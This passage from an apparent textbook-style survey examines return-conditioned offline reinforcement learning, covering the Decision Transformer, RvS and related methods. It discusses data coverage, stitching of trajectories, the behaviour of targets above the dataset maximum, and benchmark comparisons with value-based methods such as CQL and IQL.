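Sometimes the low-return trajectories mislead the model about which action is better. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a deterministic environment that has four states. A good first action leads to a state where one action earns a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is. A bad first action leads to a similar state where the reward is only 0.5. In both states, the other action leads to a dead end with no further rewards. In a 20-step episode, the best possible return is 19 after the good first action and 9.5 after the bad one.

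The behaviour policy takes each first action half the time. It then takes the paying action only 10% of the time in the better state, but 50% of the time in the worse one. To earn exactly $k$, it needs $k$ paying actions in a row after the good start, which has probability $0.9\times0.1^k$ (the 0.9 is for leaving afterwards). After the bad start it needs $2k$ in a row, with probability $0.5\times0.25^k$. For a perfectly trained model, the reweighting formula gives:

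| Target | Chance after the good action | Chance after the bad action | Model's probability of the good action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 12.5% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.0009% | 0.05% | 2% |
| 9 | 0.00000009% | 0.0002% | 0.05% |
| 10 or more | at most 0.00000001% | 0 | 100% |

For every whole-number target from 1 to 9, the model is more likely to choose the bad first action than the good one, increasingly so as the target rises. With a target of 0, it is more likely to choose the good action, but only because the behaviour policy usually follows that action with mistakes that leave the return at 0, and the model then copies those mistakes.

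Targets of 10 or more single out the good action, but the behaviour policy reaches them in only $0.5\times0.1^{10}$ of its episodes, or one in 20 billion. For episodes of $H$ steps, Brandfonbrener and colleagues put the chance of a return above $H/2$ at no more than $10^{-H/2}$, so the data needed grows exponentially with episode length.

In a dataset of 10,000 recorded episodes, the highest return would typically be about 6, from an episode that began with the bad action. Asking the model for 6 would, at best, produce 6, which is far better than the behaviour policy's average of 0.3 but less than a third of the highest possible return.

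A value-based method needs much less data here. Among 1,000 episodes, about 50 take the good first action and then the rewarded action. Those 50 are enough for the method to learn that the rewarded action earns 1 and leaves the agent in the same state, where it can take the action again. The method can then compute the value of taking that action 19 times, even if no episode does so.

Top-percent cloning has the same difficulty as return conditioning. To learn the good first action, it would have to discard every episode with a return below 10, which again leaves one episode in 20 billion. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove similar bounds for the two methods in general. Return conditioning has the advantage of also using the trajectories that cloning discards, but it has to learn a different behaviour for each return, which may take a larger network.

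### The same task with three reward functions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested the effect of rarity with neural networks. In their simulation, a point moves around a plane with a goal region in the centre. The behaviour policy is a random walk that drifts towards the top right, and each dataset has 100 trajectories of 400 steps. The researchers kept the task and the behaviour policy the same and changed only the rewards:

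- **Ring of fire.** The goal region pays 1 per step, but a surrounding ring costs 1 per step. The ring is larger than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal usually spends more time in the ring, and few if any trajectories have a positive return. Neither RvS nor the Decision Transformer learned to achieve a positive return.
- **Sparse reward.** The goal pays 1 per step and everywhere else pays 0. Both return-conditioned models still struggled, though less severely, because any positive return now shows that the trajectory reached the goal.
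- **Dense reward.** The goal pays 1 per step, and the reward fades gradually with distance from it. Returns now distinguish between better and worse trajectories even when none is excellent. Both models did well, although the value-based method IQL did better.

The researchers tried six target returns, from 0 to 300, so a single unlucky choice does not explain the Decision Transformer's failures. TD3+BC, a simple value-based method that combines a Q-function with imitation of the data, could become unstable in training because the random walk left parts of the plane unexplored.

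Results on D4RL followed a similar pattern. IQL and TD3+BC beat the return-conditioned models on most of the datasets, with the largest gap in the ant mazes, where the behaviour policy wanders a lot. The order changed on a task where a robotic hand manipulates a pen. The dataset has only 25 human demonstrations, but they are good. The Decision Transformer beat IQL, RvS performed similarly to IQL, and TD3+BC was highly unstable. With 5,000 expert trajectories for the same task, the value-based methods recovered.

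### What value-based learning needs instead

Value-based methods do not need return coverage, but they require Bellman completeness, which means their networks must be able to represent the result of every training update, whatever values the update starts from. A larger network does not necessarily satisfy this condition.

In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) constructed a family of deterministic environments where the best policy is simple but the rewards vary irregularly from state to state. A return-conditioned network can represent the best policy with a fixed number of hidden units, whereas a Q-network of the same type needs a number that grows in proportion to the number of states. In simulations with 51 to 483 states, a return-conditioned network with 16 hidden units always found the best policy. Q-learning never did better than a policy that took the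 same action everywhere, even with much larger networks.

Three quarters of the recorded episodes in those simulations were optimal, so the data covered high returns well. The comparison therefore supports return conditioning when the data already contain excellent trajectories, but it provides little evidence about datasets without them.

### A best return that no trajectory achieved

More data can eventually include a rare return, but not one that requires combining good parts of different trajectories, which is called stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes difficulty with stitching as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer.

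Zhou and colleagues give an example with two steps. At each step, the agent chooses between an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0, and then moves on to the next state regardless of its choice. The best return is therefore 2. The dataset has two trajectories:

| Trajectory | First action | Return-to-go at step 1 | Second action | Return-to-go at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pays 0 | 1 | Pays 1 | 1 |
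| B | Pays 1 | 1 | Pays 0 | 0 |

The data include every action in every state and show which ones earn reward. But the label at step 1 is 1 for both actions, because it sums the rewards over the rest of the trajectory. A return of 2 never appears in the training labels, so when a user asks for it, the labels give the model no basis for choosing one first action over the other.

The model's behaviour then depends on how it generalises. Zhou and colleagues assume that it uses a mixture of what it learned from recorded sequences that end in the same state. At step 1 the only label in those sequences is 1, which preceded each action equally often, so the model chooses at random. Half the time it takes the action that gives a reward of 0, after which it can collect at most 1. Its average return is therefore no higher than 1.5. A real network might happen to extrapolate in the right direction,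 but nothing in the data would train it to do so.

A second construction by Zhou and colleagues does not depend on this assumption. Its simplest version has two environments, each with a single state and two steps:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards at step 1 | Left 0, right 1 | Left 1, right 0 |
| Rewards at step 2 | Left 1, right 0 | Left 1, right 0 |
| Recorded trajectories | Left–left and right–right | Left–right and right–left |
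| Labels at step 1 | Left 1, right 1 | Left 1, right 1 |
| Labels at step 2 | Left 1, right 0 | Left 1, right 0 |

The best return is 2 in both environments, but the first action must be right in Environment 1 and left in Environment 2. A model given only the state and the return-to-go gets identical training data in both. When a user asks for a return of 2, the model's average return must therefore be at least 0.5 too low in one of them, whatever it does at step 1. Changing the network or adding data can't fix this, because the labels combine the individual rewards into totals.

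### Where stitching fails in practice

Stitching can be even harder for a model that uses earlier steps as input. Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a wall in their point-mass environment and recorded two types of trajectory. Some went upwards from the starting area without reaching the goal, and others began at the left side and went to the goal. To reach the goal from the starting area, a model has to follow the first type and then switch to the second.

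RvS managed this almost as well as the value-based methods. The Decision Transformer failed completely, because every trajectory in its data that began in the starting area continued upwards, and it used the history to predict further upward movement. With a third type of trajectory added, which went right from the starting area, RvS also failed, doing no better than top-percent cloning. It had succeeded earlier by copying the usual behaviour until it reached states where the return labels pointed to the goal, but the usual behaviour no longer led to those states.

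Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, tested stitching by removing the best trajectories from Hopper's medium-replay data. After each removal, CQL achieved a higher return than the best remaining trajectory, but the Decision Transformer never did.

Stitching may not require the step-by-step updates of value-based learning, although these results suggest it does. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) found that Monte Carlo methods, which learn values from complete recorded outcomes, can also stitch. Larger value networks also generalised better under either kind of training. The experiments used networks that estimate values, so they don't show that a larger Decision Transformer would stitch. But they suggest that part of the problem is ordinary generalisation, which often improves with scale.

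### Relabelling returns with learned values

The Q-learning Decision Transformer changes the labels before training. It first uses CQL to estimate $V(s)$, the return that a good policy could collect from each state. It then works backwards through each trajectory and computes

$$R_{t-1}=r_{t-1}+\max\{R_t,\;V(s_t)\}.$$

If a trajectory earns less after reaching a state than that state's estimated value, the rule credits the earlier steps with the estimated value instead of the lower return. In the two-step example, the second state has a value of 1. Trajectory B took the rewarded action first and then collected nothing, so its label at step 1 rises from 1 to 1 + 1 = 2. Trajectory A's label stays at 0 + 1 = 1. A request for a return of 2 now matches the label on the rewarded action. Trajectory B's second action keeps its label of 0, so the rule gives that mistake no credit.

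After the first step, the target falls to 1, which matches the label of the rewarded action at step 2. A model given only the current state and target would take that action and collect a total of 2. A Decision Transformer is also given its action from step 1, and in the data the rewarded action at step 1 was always followed by the action with reward 0. It still has to learn to ignore this history, and relabelling does not teach it to.

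In a small grid world, Yamagata and colleagues recorded 100 episodes of random movement and made sure that none had a positive return. The best possible return was 50, and the best recorded return was −10. The Q-learning Decision Transformer averaged 42.2, CQL 40.0, and the ordinary Decision Transformer 15.9. Even the ordinary model did better than any episode in its data, so it can stitch to some extent.

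On D4RL's two-dimensional mazes, relabelling improved the Decision Transformer's score on five of the eight datasets, though CQL alone scored higher on seven of the eight. The combination was more useful when the researchers withheld all rewards until the end of the episode, which makes values hard to learn. On Walker2d's medium data, for example, CQL scored 0.1, the Decision Transformer 71.0 and the relabelled version 67.5. CQL's failure did little harm to the relabelled model because the rule only raises labels, and CQL's errors are usually underestimates.

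The relabelling method assumes that its value estimates are never too high. On Walker2d's medium-replay data with delayed rewards, CQL overestimated the value of most states, and relabelling lowered the score from 64.6 to 30.3. Making CQL more conservative raised the score to 46.9, still below the score without relabelling. An overestimated value does the same damage as a lucky return, because it labels an action with a higher return than the action can be expected to produce.

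### Generating the missing trajectories

Zhou and colleagues leave the labels alone and add new trajectories. Their method has four steps:

1. Train one network to predict the next state and reward, and another to imitate the behaviour policy.
2. Run the imitation inside the learned environment, from starting states in the data.
3. Keep only the simulated trajectories with a predicted return above the dataset maximum.
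4. Train a return-conditioned model on those trajectories, and ask it for the highest return among them.

In the two-step example, the imitation policy takes each action half the time in both states, so a quarter of the simulated trajectories earn 2. Only these exceed the dataset maximum of 1. The training data now includes the best return, and the model can learn it in the usual way.

The researchers tested this in a maze where half the recorded trajectories reached the goal by a long detour and the other half took the first part of the short route but stopped. The highest recorded return was 71.8. Over four training runs, the average returns were:

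| Method | Average return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Return conditioning on simulated trajectories | 91.5 | 7.1 |
| MOPO, a value-based method with a learned environment | 77.9 | 41.9 |
| Decision Transformer, target set to the dataset maximum | 57.2 | 4.1 |
| Cloning the top 10% | 54.0 | 9.2 |
| CQL | 34.8 | 24.9 |

The method also worked on three simulated robot-arm tasks in which some trajectories completed only the first phase and others only the second. It succeeded in 48% to 68% of attempts, compared with 11% to 34% for CQL and none for the Decision Transformer. Imitating all the data without return labels succeeded 61% of the time on the easiest task, so the simulated trajectories added only 7 percentage points there.

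The method depends on the quality of the two networks in step 1. On the task of picking up an object and placing it in a tray, replacing the environment model with a simpler network reduced the success rate from 48% to zero. Replacing the imitation network with one that could represent only a single typical action in each state also reduced it to zero, because the new network could not switch between the two kinds of trajectory. Step 3 is also risky because a trajectory's predicted return can exceed the dataset maximum through prediction error as well as through good actions. Zhou and colleagues leave random environments as an open problem.

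Simulation helps with stitching more than with rarity, because an accurate imitation of the behaviour policy achieves high returns no more often than the original did. In the four-state example with a dataset maximum of 6, simulated trajectories with returns above 6 would start with the bad action about 1,200 times as often as with the good one, so training on them would reinforce the original mistake.

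### Asking for the best recorded return at every step

Liu and colleagues propose a method called reinforced return-conditioned supervised learning, or R²CSL. At each step, it sets the target to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state at that step in any trajectory, instead of subtracting the last reward from the previous target.

Their example has one state, three steps and three actions. In each recorded trajectory, the behaviour policy repeats the same action. The table gives the reward for each step, with the return-to-go in brackets:

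| Trajectory | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 throughout | 70 (80) | 0 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Action 2 throughout | 65 (81) | 15 (16) | 1 (1) |
| Action 3 throughout | 40 (75) | 20 (35) | 15 (15) |

With ordinary conditioning, the best initial target return is 81. The model takes action 2 and receives 65, which leaves a target of 16, and it continues with action 2 to the end. R²CSL also starts with a target of 81 and takes action 2, but it then sets the target to 35 at step 2 and 15 at step 3. Both targets lead to action 3, so it collects 65 + 20 + 15 = 100.

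In deterministic environments, a perfectly trained model that chooses its targets this way never does worse than one that starts with a covered target and subtracts each reward received. Liu and colleagues also prove a bound for limited data that resembles Theorem 2 and still divides by return coverage. Here, coverage is measured for the highest return-to-go from each state, which can be much more common than trajectories that combine a good start with that same finish.

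The best possible return in the table is 105, from taking action 1 and then action 3 twice. R²CSL misses it because action 1 was followed by poor choices, which lowered its label to 80, just below the 81 for action 2. In the two-step example, the method would choose the first action at random and then take the rewarded action, for an average of 1.5. It corrects the target only after reaching a state, so a misleading label can still lead it to the wrong state.

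To address this, Liu and colleagues also propose relabelling the data. Working backwards, the program replaces each return-to-go with the immediate reward plus the best return-to-go available from the next state, if that sum is higher. One pass changes the three labels at step 1 to 105, 100 and 75, so the model takes action 1 and collects 105. In a deterministic environment with $H$ steps, $H-1$ passes are enough to find the best policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy sometimes takes. After that, the labels are the optimal Q-values, and the procedure has become a form of value-based learning.

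With continuous states, the program rarely meets the same state twice, so it can't look up the highest recorded return and needs a network to estimate a value near the top of the range. Liu and colleagues compare an expectile, the weighted average that IQL uses, with a quantile. At step 2 of the example, the recorded returns-to-go are 10, 16 and 35. An expectile with weight 0.9 gives 31, a return that no action produced, while the 0.9 quantile gives 35.

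The quantile must also suit the data. In a point-mass maze where 10% of the trajectories showed how to reach the goal, a setting of 0.95 enabled stitching but 0.85 did not. When only 1% showed it, 0.90 failed and stitching required 0.99. A user who doesn't know how rare the useful trajectories are can't be sure which setting is high enough, and a setting that is too high makes the estimate depend on a few extreme returns.

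On the nine walking-robot datasets, Liu and colleagues compared R²CSL with RvS using three fixed targets, set at 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's:

| Dataset | RvS, 70% | RvS, 90% | RvS, 110% | R²CSL with a 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 15.2 | 9.6 | 5.2 | 38.7 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 | 105.2 |
| Average of all nine | 54.5 | 58.2 | 55.9 | 66.9 |

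Raising the target hurt performance on the first of these datasets and improved it on the second, and R²CSL did well on both without a hand-picked target. Its average is below the 71.7 that Emmons and colleagues obtained by tuning RvS's target for each task, though differences between the experiments may explain some of the gap. Applying R²CSL to the Decision Transformer raised the average only slightly, from 74.7 to 76.5.

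The gains nearly vanish in the medium-sized ant mazes, where stitching matters most. R²CSL scored at most 0.5 out of 100 there when built on RvS, and at most 3.4 when built on the Decision Transformer. Adding a learned Q-function raised the score to about 50 on one of these mazes, so choosing better targets from the recorded returns was not enough. Liu and colleagues did not report results for repeated relabelling.

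R²CSL also makes the problem of luck worse in random environments, because it looks for the highest recorded return at every step, not just at the start. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy their method aims for can be arbitrarily poor in such environments, and that they have no theoretical solution within return-conditioned learning.

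## Targets above everything in the data

Users often train an ordinary return-conditioned model on mediocre data and then ask it for an expert's return or more. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that the initial target is generally set above the maximum theoretical return to push the model towards better trajectories. Their target for Hopper is 7,200, more than twice the official expert score of 3,234. They also warn that targets much too high or too low hurt performance.

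Rawat describes a target return far above those in the data as a request to extrapolate. The training loss does not constrain the model's output for such targets, because it covers only returns the behaviour policy achieved.

Suppose that in some state, the recorded torque at a robot's knee is 0.2 when the return-to-go is 1,000, 0.4 when it is 2,000, and 0.6 when it is 3,000, the highest in the data. A user asks for a return of 6,000. One network continues the straight line and outputs 1.2, beyond the motor's limit of 1. Another levels off at 0.6, and a third bends back down to 0. All three fit the data perfectly, so they have the same training loss. Which one the user gets depends on the architecture and on randomness in training.

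Each hidden unit in RvS outputs either zero or a straight-line function of its input, so a graph of the network's output against the target is a series of straight segments. Beyond the last bend, the output changes at a constant rate however high the target goes. The few trajectories with the highest returns largely determine that rate, and if it is wrong, the error in the output grows as the target moves further from the data. Walker2d needs six torques that work together at every step, so such errors can easily make the walker fall.

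### Early evidence for extrapolation

In the first experiments, Chen and colleagues varied the Decision Transformer's target return widely on the Atari games and on the robots' medium-replay data. Target and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task and almost equal on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. On Seaquest, a submarine game, targets above the dataset maximum produced returns higher than any in the data. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

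The Seaquest result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the recorded play was poor. On a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, the Decision Transformer scored 2.5 with a target of five times the dataset maximum. Behaviour cloning, which has no target, scored 2.1. A model can beat the best recorded episode just by playing consistently in a way the recording agent managed only some of the time. A return above the dataset maximum therefore does not by itself show that the model has learned what a larger target means.

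### A peak and then a collapse

Nguyen and colleagues described three possible ways for the achieved return to change as the target return rises past the dataset maximum. In the ideal case, the achieved return keeps rising with the target. In the reliable case, it levels off near the dataset maximum. In the unreliable case, it peaks near the dataset maximum and then drops sharply.

Nguyen and colleagues trained RvS and the Decision Transformer on Walker2d's medium-replay, medium, and medium-expert datasets. When the target return exceeded the maximum in the data, RvS's performance collapsed on medium-replay but held up well on the other two. They attribute the difference to data quality, since the medium-replay data contain few examples of how actions should change for a high target. The Decision Transformer did not collapse on any of the three datasets.

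They attribute the Decision Transformer's stability to its ability to ignore the target. At each position, a transformer's attention layers average information from the available tokens, using weights the network computes. If the states and earlier actions are enough to predict the next action well, the network can give the return tokens very little weight. A history of 20 steps is often enough. Chen and colleagues had suggested that this history lets the transformer identify which policy produced the actions, in which case the return label adds little. RvS receives only the current state and the target return, so it has to use the return to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

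To test this explanation, Nguyen and colleagues built a modified Decision Transformer that joins each state and its return-to-go into a single token, so the attention layers can no longer attend to the state without the return. Over ten training runs, this change made the achieved return depend strongly on the target and fall quickly once the target was outside the range of the data.

The collapse can be severe. When Nguyen and colleagues asked RvS for the expert return on all nine walking-robot datasets, it averaged 64.6, while Emmons and colleagues had obtained 71.7 by tuning the target for each task. The drop was largest on HalfCheetah, where RvS scored 16.2 on the medium data and −0.4 on the medium-replay data, slightly worse than random actions. Cloning the medium data scores about 43, so the expert target was more than double the recorded policy's usual return. On Hopper's medium-expert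 data, which contain expert trajectories, RvS scored 108.8 with the same kind of target.

### Robust or insensitive?

A model that survives an excessive target may be robust, or it may be insensitive to all targets. The difference shows only at lower targets. With a dataset maximum of 3,000, four imaginary models might achieve these returns:

| Model | Target 1,000 | Target 2,000 | Target 3,000 | Target 6,000 |
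|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Robust | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Insensitive | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Unreliable | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 300 |

A user who tests only the target of 6,000 would find the insensitive model almost as good as the robust one. But the insensitive model's return of 2,500 comes from whatever behaviour it learned to imitate, and the user can't raise or lower it by changing the target. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives clinical treatment as a case where this control matters, because a doctor may want to trade some benefit for a lower risk of side effects. The paper describes the target return as an unreliable control signal where the data are thin and near the edge of the recorded range.

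Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, found direct signs that a Decision Transformer can be insensitive to its target return. They trained one on medium-replay data from a four-legged robot. Its first attention layer gave most of its weight to states and very little to returns-to-go, and the returns the robot achieved differed greatly from the targets.

Their replacement, the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, processes the returns-to-go separately from the states and actions. It then combines them in two ways:

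- An additional attention layer lets each state or action token draw on the recent returns-to-go and nothing else. Its weights must still sum to 1, so states and actions cannot take weight away from the returns.
- At each step, small networks use the current return-to-go to compute a scale $1+\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$. The model replaces each state or action vector $x$ with $(1+\gamma)\,x+\beta$, after first normalising $x$.

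Tanaka and colleagues tested seven evenly spaced targets per dataset, from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of recorded returns. They rescaled this range to 0–100 and measured the average gap between target and achieved return. On this scale, a model that always earned 50 would have an average gap of 28.6.

| Dataset | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ant medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
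| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Hopper medium | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |
| Seaquest | 42.5 | 21.0 |

The new model had a lower error on all 12 robot datasets and all four Atari games. Removing either the additional attention layer or the scale and shift increased the error, and the scale and shift mattered more.

A model's insensitivity to the target return depends on the data as well as the architecture. The ordinary Decision Transformer's error of 7.2 on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data is far too low for an insensitive model, and it fits the close match that Chen and colleagues saw there. On HalfCheetah's medium data, both models had larger errors than a model that always earned 50 would have had. One likely reason is that these data come from a single policy. Its returns vary more because of small accidents than because of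 different behaviour, so a model can learn little from them about how to earn more or less.

### What happens outside the recorded range

Tanaka and colleagues set no target above the highest return in their data. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested targets across the full D4RL scale, including levels far above the returns in some datasets. They did this to motivate Q-ALIGN DT, which uses learned values to make the model respond to the target. In their plots, the returns existing models achieve are far from the targets, and on HalfCheetah those returns barely change with the target.

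They summarised each curve by its root mean squared error, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. It helps to know what this number would be for curves of different shapes. On HalfCheetah's medium and medium-replay data, good return-conditioned models score about 42. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, then:

| Imaginary model | Error |
|---|---|
| Follows the target up to 42, then stays at 42 | 25.5 |
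| Earns 42 whatever the target | 30.0 |
| Follows the target up to 42, then drops to 0 | 55.6 |

The Decision Transformer's errors were 29.2 on the medium data and 30.9 on the medium-replay data, close to those of a model that does not respond to the target at all. The medium-replay result conflicts with the two earlier studies, in which the Decision Transformer did follow targets on that data. Differences in code and target range may explain the disagreement, but Yang and Zhang do not resolve it.

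The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer had an error of 25.2 on the medium data, about what a robust model would have. On the medium-replay data its error was 50.2, although Tanaka and colleagues had measured an almost perfect response within the recorded range of the same dataset. The error would be smaller if its achieved returns had simply levelled off near 42, so they must have fallen a long way for many of the higher targets, much as they did for the modified transformer that Nguyen and colleagues tested. A model that follows the target closely within the range of the data may still respond badly to targets outside that range.

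Models that combine a transformer with a Q-function can be even less responsive. Two of them, QT and QCS, had average errors of 34.2 and 32.8 across the nine datasets, compared with 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. Yang and Zhang explain that these methods push the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated values, whatever return the user asked for. This insensitivity can be an advantage for someone who only wants the highest possible return.

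### Are the earlier returns-to-go necessary?

A Decision Transformer receives a return-to-go for every recent step. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that all but the latest are redundant. The earlier values add only the past rewards, because the difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward between them. In the earlier four-step episode, the sequence 10, 8, 8, 3 gives past rewards of 2, 0 and 5 and a current return-to-go of 3. In the standard theory of decision-making with incomplete information, past observations and actions already contain everything relevant to the next decision, so the model doesn't need the past rewards.

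The Decoupled Decision Transformer passes only states and actions through the transformer, then uses the latest return-to-go to scale and shift the output before a final layer predicts the action. On the nine walking-robot datasets it averaged 82.6, compared with 75.0 for the ordinary Decision Transformer. Almost half of the total gain came from Hopper's medium data, where the score rose from 68.3 to 99.4. Keeping the original design and only hiding the older returns-to-go gave an average of 75.3, so the older returns contributed almost nothing, and the improvement came from changing how the latest one enters the network.

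Wang and colleagues did not vary the target, so we can't tell from the higher scores whether the model responds to it. The same uncertainty applies to the group's later model in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, which on the walking robots also uses the return-to-go to scale and shift the transformer's output. That model scored 43.0 on HalfCheetah's medium data with a target of 12,000. It clearly did not collapse, but either a robust model or one that ignores its target could have produced that score.

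An experiment outside robotics suggests that the latest return-to-go can have very little influence when the older ones are present. Wang (2026), in *Auditing Return Conditioning as a Control Knob*, trained a Decision Transformer on film ratings to predict the genre of the next film that a person would rate. The return-to-go was the sum of the person's next 20 ratings, each scaled to a maximum of 1. Wang then raised the target from 9.7 to 17.7, which is from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the recorded values:

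| Change to the input | Change in the share of crime films among the predictions |
|---|---|
| Latest return-to-go only | 1.8 percentage points |
| All 20 returns-to-go | 23.6 percentage points |
| All 20, in a model trained on shuffled returns | 2.1 percentage points |

Adjacent returns-to-go are calculated from mostly the same future ratings, so changing only one makes it inconsistent with its neighbours. Changing all 20 values removes the inconsistency but creates a history that no real user could have. On a second dataset, of anime ratings, no genre's share moved by more than about 0.3 percentage points even when all 20 changed.

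Neither intervention exactly matches ordinary use, where a higher initial target raises every later return-to-go by the same amount. Wang also used only recorded histories and never measured what a recommender would achieve. Still, when only the latest target changed, the average rating of correctly predicted films rose by just 0.004 stars, which suggests that a visible change in a model's behaviour does not necessarily lead to higher returns.

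### How an unmet target grows during an episode

A target that starts inside the range of the data can leave it as the episode goes on. Suppose the best recorded trajectory earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps, and a user asks for its return of 1,000. The model earns only 0.5 per step, so the shortfall accumulates in the remaining target:

| Steps completed | Remaining target | Steps left | Needed per step | Best recorded return-to-go |
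|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 750 | 500 | 1.5 | 500 |
| 900 | 550 | 100 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 990 | 505 | 10 | 50.5 | 10 |

After 900 steps, the model has to earn 5.5 per step to meet the request, although nothing in the data ever earned more than 1. In general, if the user asks for $g$ per step and the model earns $r$, then after a fraction $f$ of the episode the remaining request per step is

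$$g+(g-r)\,\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Halfway through the episode, the return requested per remaining step has risen by the shortfall per step. After 90% of the episode it has risen by nine times that shortfall, and after 99%, by 99 times.

This drift affects the inputs of the two main models differently. The Decision Transformer receives the total, 550. Totals of that size appear in its training data, but only much earlier in an episode. RvS, as Nguyen and colleagues run it, receives the average per remaining step, 5.5, which is higher than any input in its training data. This may be another reason RvS collapses more readily, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the modified transformer collapsed too.

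If a model responds to the inflated target with worse actions, it earns less, and the target drifts further. The drift does no harm if the model is insensitive to the target. With a target of 7,200 on Hopper, drift is almost certain, because even an agent that earned the official expert score would end the episode 3,966 short.

Low targets can drift in the opposite direction. In Tanaka and colleagues' tests with the four-legged robot, the Decision Transformer kept collecting reward after it had reached its target. The remaining target fell almost in a straight line and ended far below zero for every target they tried. A model that responded to the target would have collected reward more slowly as the remaining target approached zero. The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer did this, and its remaining target ended much closer to zero.

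Drift also matters in commercial systems. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) describes a system for sending notifications and warns that repeated subtraction could take the return-to-go too far from its distribution in the data. To avoid this, the system predicts the return-to-go from the history at each step. Liu and colleagues' R²CSL method also avoids accumulated shortfalls because it looks up a new target from the data at every step.

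### ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning

Nguyen and colleagues proposed ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning (CWBC) to prevent the collapse during training, so that users could ask for the expert return without tuning. CWBC trains more often on high-return trajectories and adds a penalty that teaches the model how to act when the target is higher than any return in the data.

For the first part, the program divides the range of recorded returns into 20 groups. It draws a trajectory from group $b$ with a probability proportional to

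$$\frac{f_b}{f_b+\lambda}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{r_{\max}-\bar r_b}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $f_b$ is the group's share of the trajectories, $\bar r_b$ its average return and $r_{\max}$ the dataset maximum. Nguyen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the robot tasks, and $\kappa$ to the gap between the dataset maximum and the 90th percentile of returns. The exponential favours groups with high returns. The fraction is close to 1 for common groups but smaller for very rare ones, which keeps one or two exceptional trajectories from dominating.

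As an example with only three groups, take 1,000 trajectories with a maximum return of 4,000 and a 90th percentile of 3,000, so that $\kappa$ is 1,000:

| Average return | Share of the data | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 19% | 39% |
| 4,000 | 1% | 56% |

This weighting addresses the rarity of high returns but doesn't correct for luck. Trajectories in the same group get the same weight, so lucky and skilful ones with equal returns keep their original proportions. With unlimited data and perfect training, the weighting wouldn't change the model's first action for any recorded return.

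The second part applies to trajectories in the top 5% by return. The program adds a random amount $\varepsilon$ to every return-to-go in such a trajectory, enough to lift the initial one to at least the dataset maximum. It then penalises the model for departing from the recorded actions. For RvS, the penalty is the average over the trajectory of

$$\left\lVert a_t-\pi\!\left(s_t,\;\frac{\hat R_t+\varepsilon}{H-t+1}\right)\right\rVert^2.$$

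If the dataset maximum is 4,000 and a trajectory returned 3,900, $\varepsilon$ lies between 100 and about 3,560. The model therefore learns to take the actions that earned 3,900 when the initial target is anywhere from 4,000 to about 7,460. In the knee torque example, the penalty favours the network that levels off at 0.6.

The penalty also prepares RvS for drift, because $\varepsilon$ stays the same as the number of remaining steps falls. With 100 steps left, an $\varepsilon$ of 2,000 raises the input by 20 per step. RvS therefore trains on inflated late-episode inputs like those that an unmet target produces.

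### What the repair achieved

Nguyen and colleagues used the same settings for all nine walking-robot datasets and always asked for the expert return. Over ten training runs, the average scores were:

| Dataset | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision Transformer | Decision Transformer with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
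| Walker2d medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Average of all nine | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

More than 60% of RvS's total gain came from the first two rows, where it had collapsed most severely. The Decision Transformer had less to gain because it hadn't collapsed, and it improved mostly on the medium-replay data. Both models still averaged less than CQL's 80.6.

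For RvS, the penalty was the essential part. Weighting alone lowered the score from 16.2 to 4.0 on HalfCheetah's medium data and from 73.3 to 54.5 on Walker2d's. The penalty alone raised the HalfCheetah score to 40.7. Weighting trains the network more on high returns but does not constrain its output for still higher ones. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, combining the two worked best, scoring 72.8 compared with 61.2 for weighting alone and 62.0 for the penalty alone. With the penalty kept, replacing the weighting with a filter for the top 10% of trajectories gave only 53.9.

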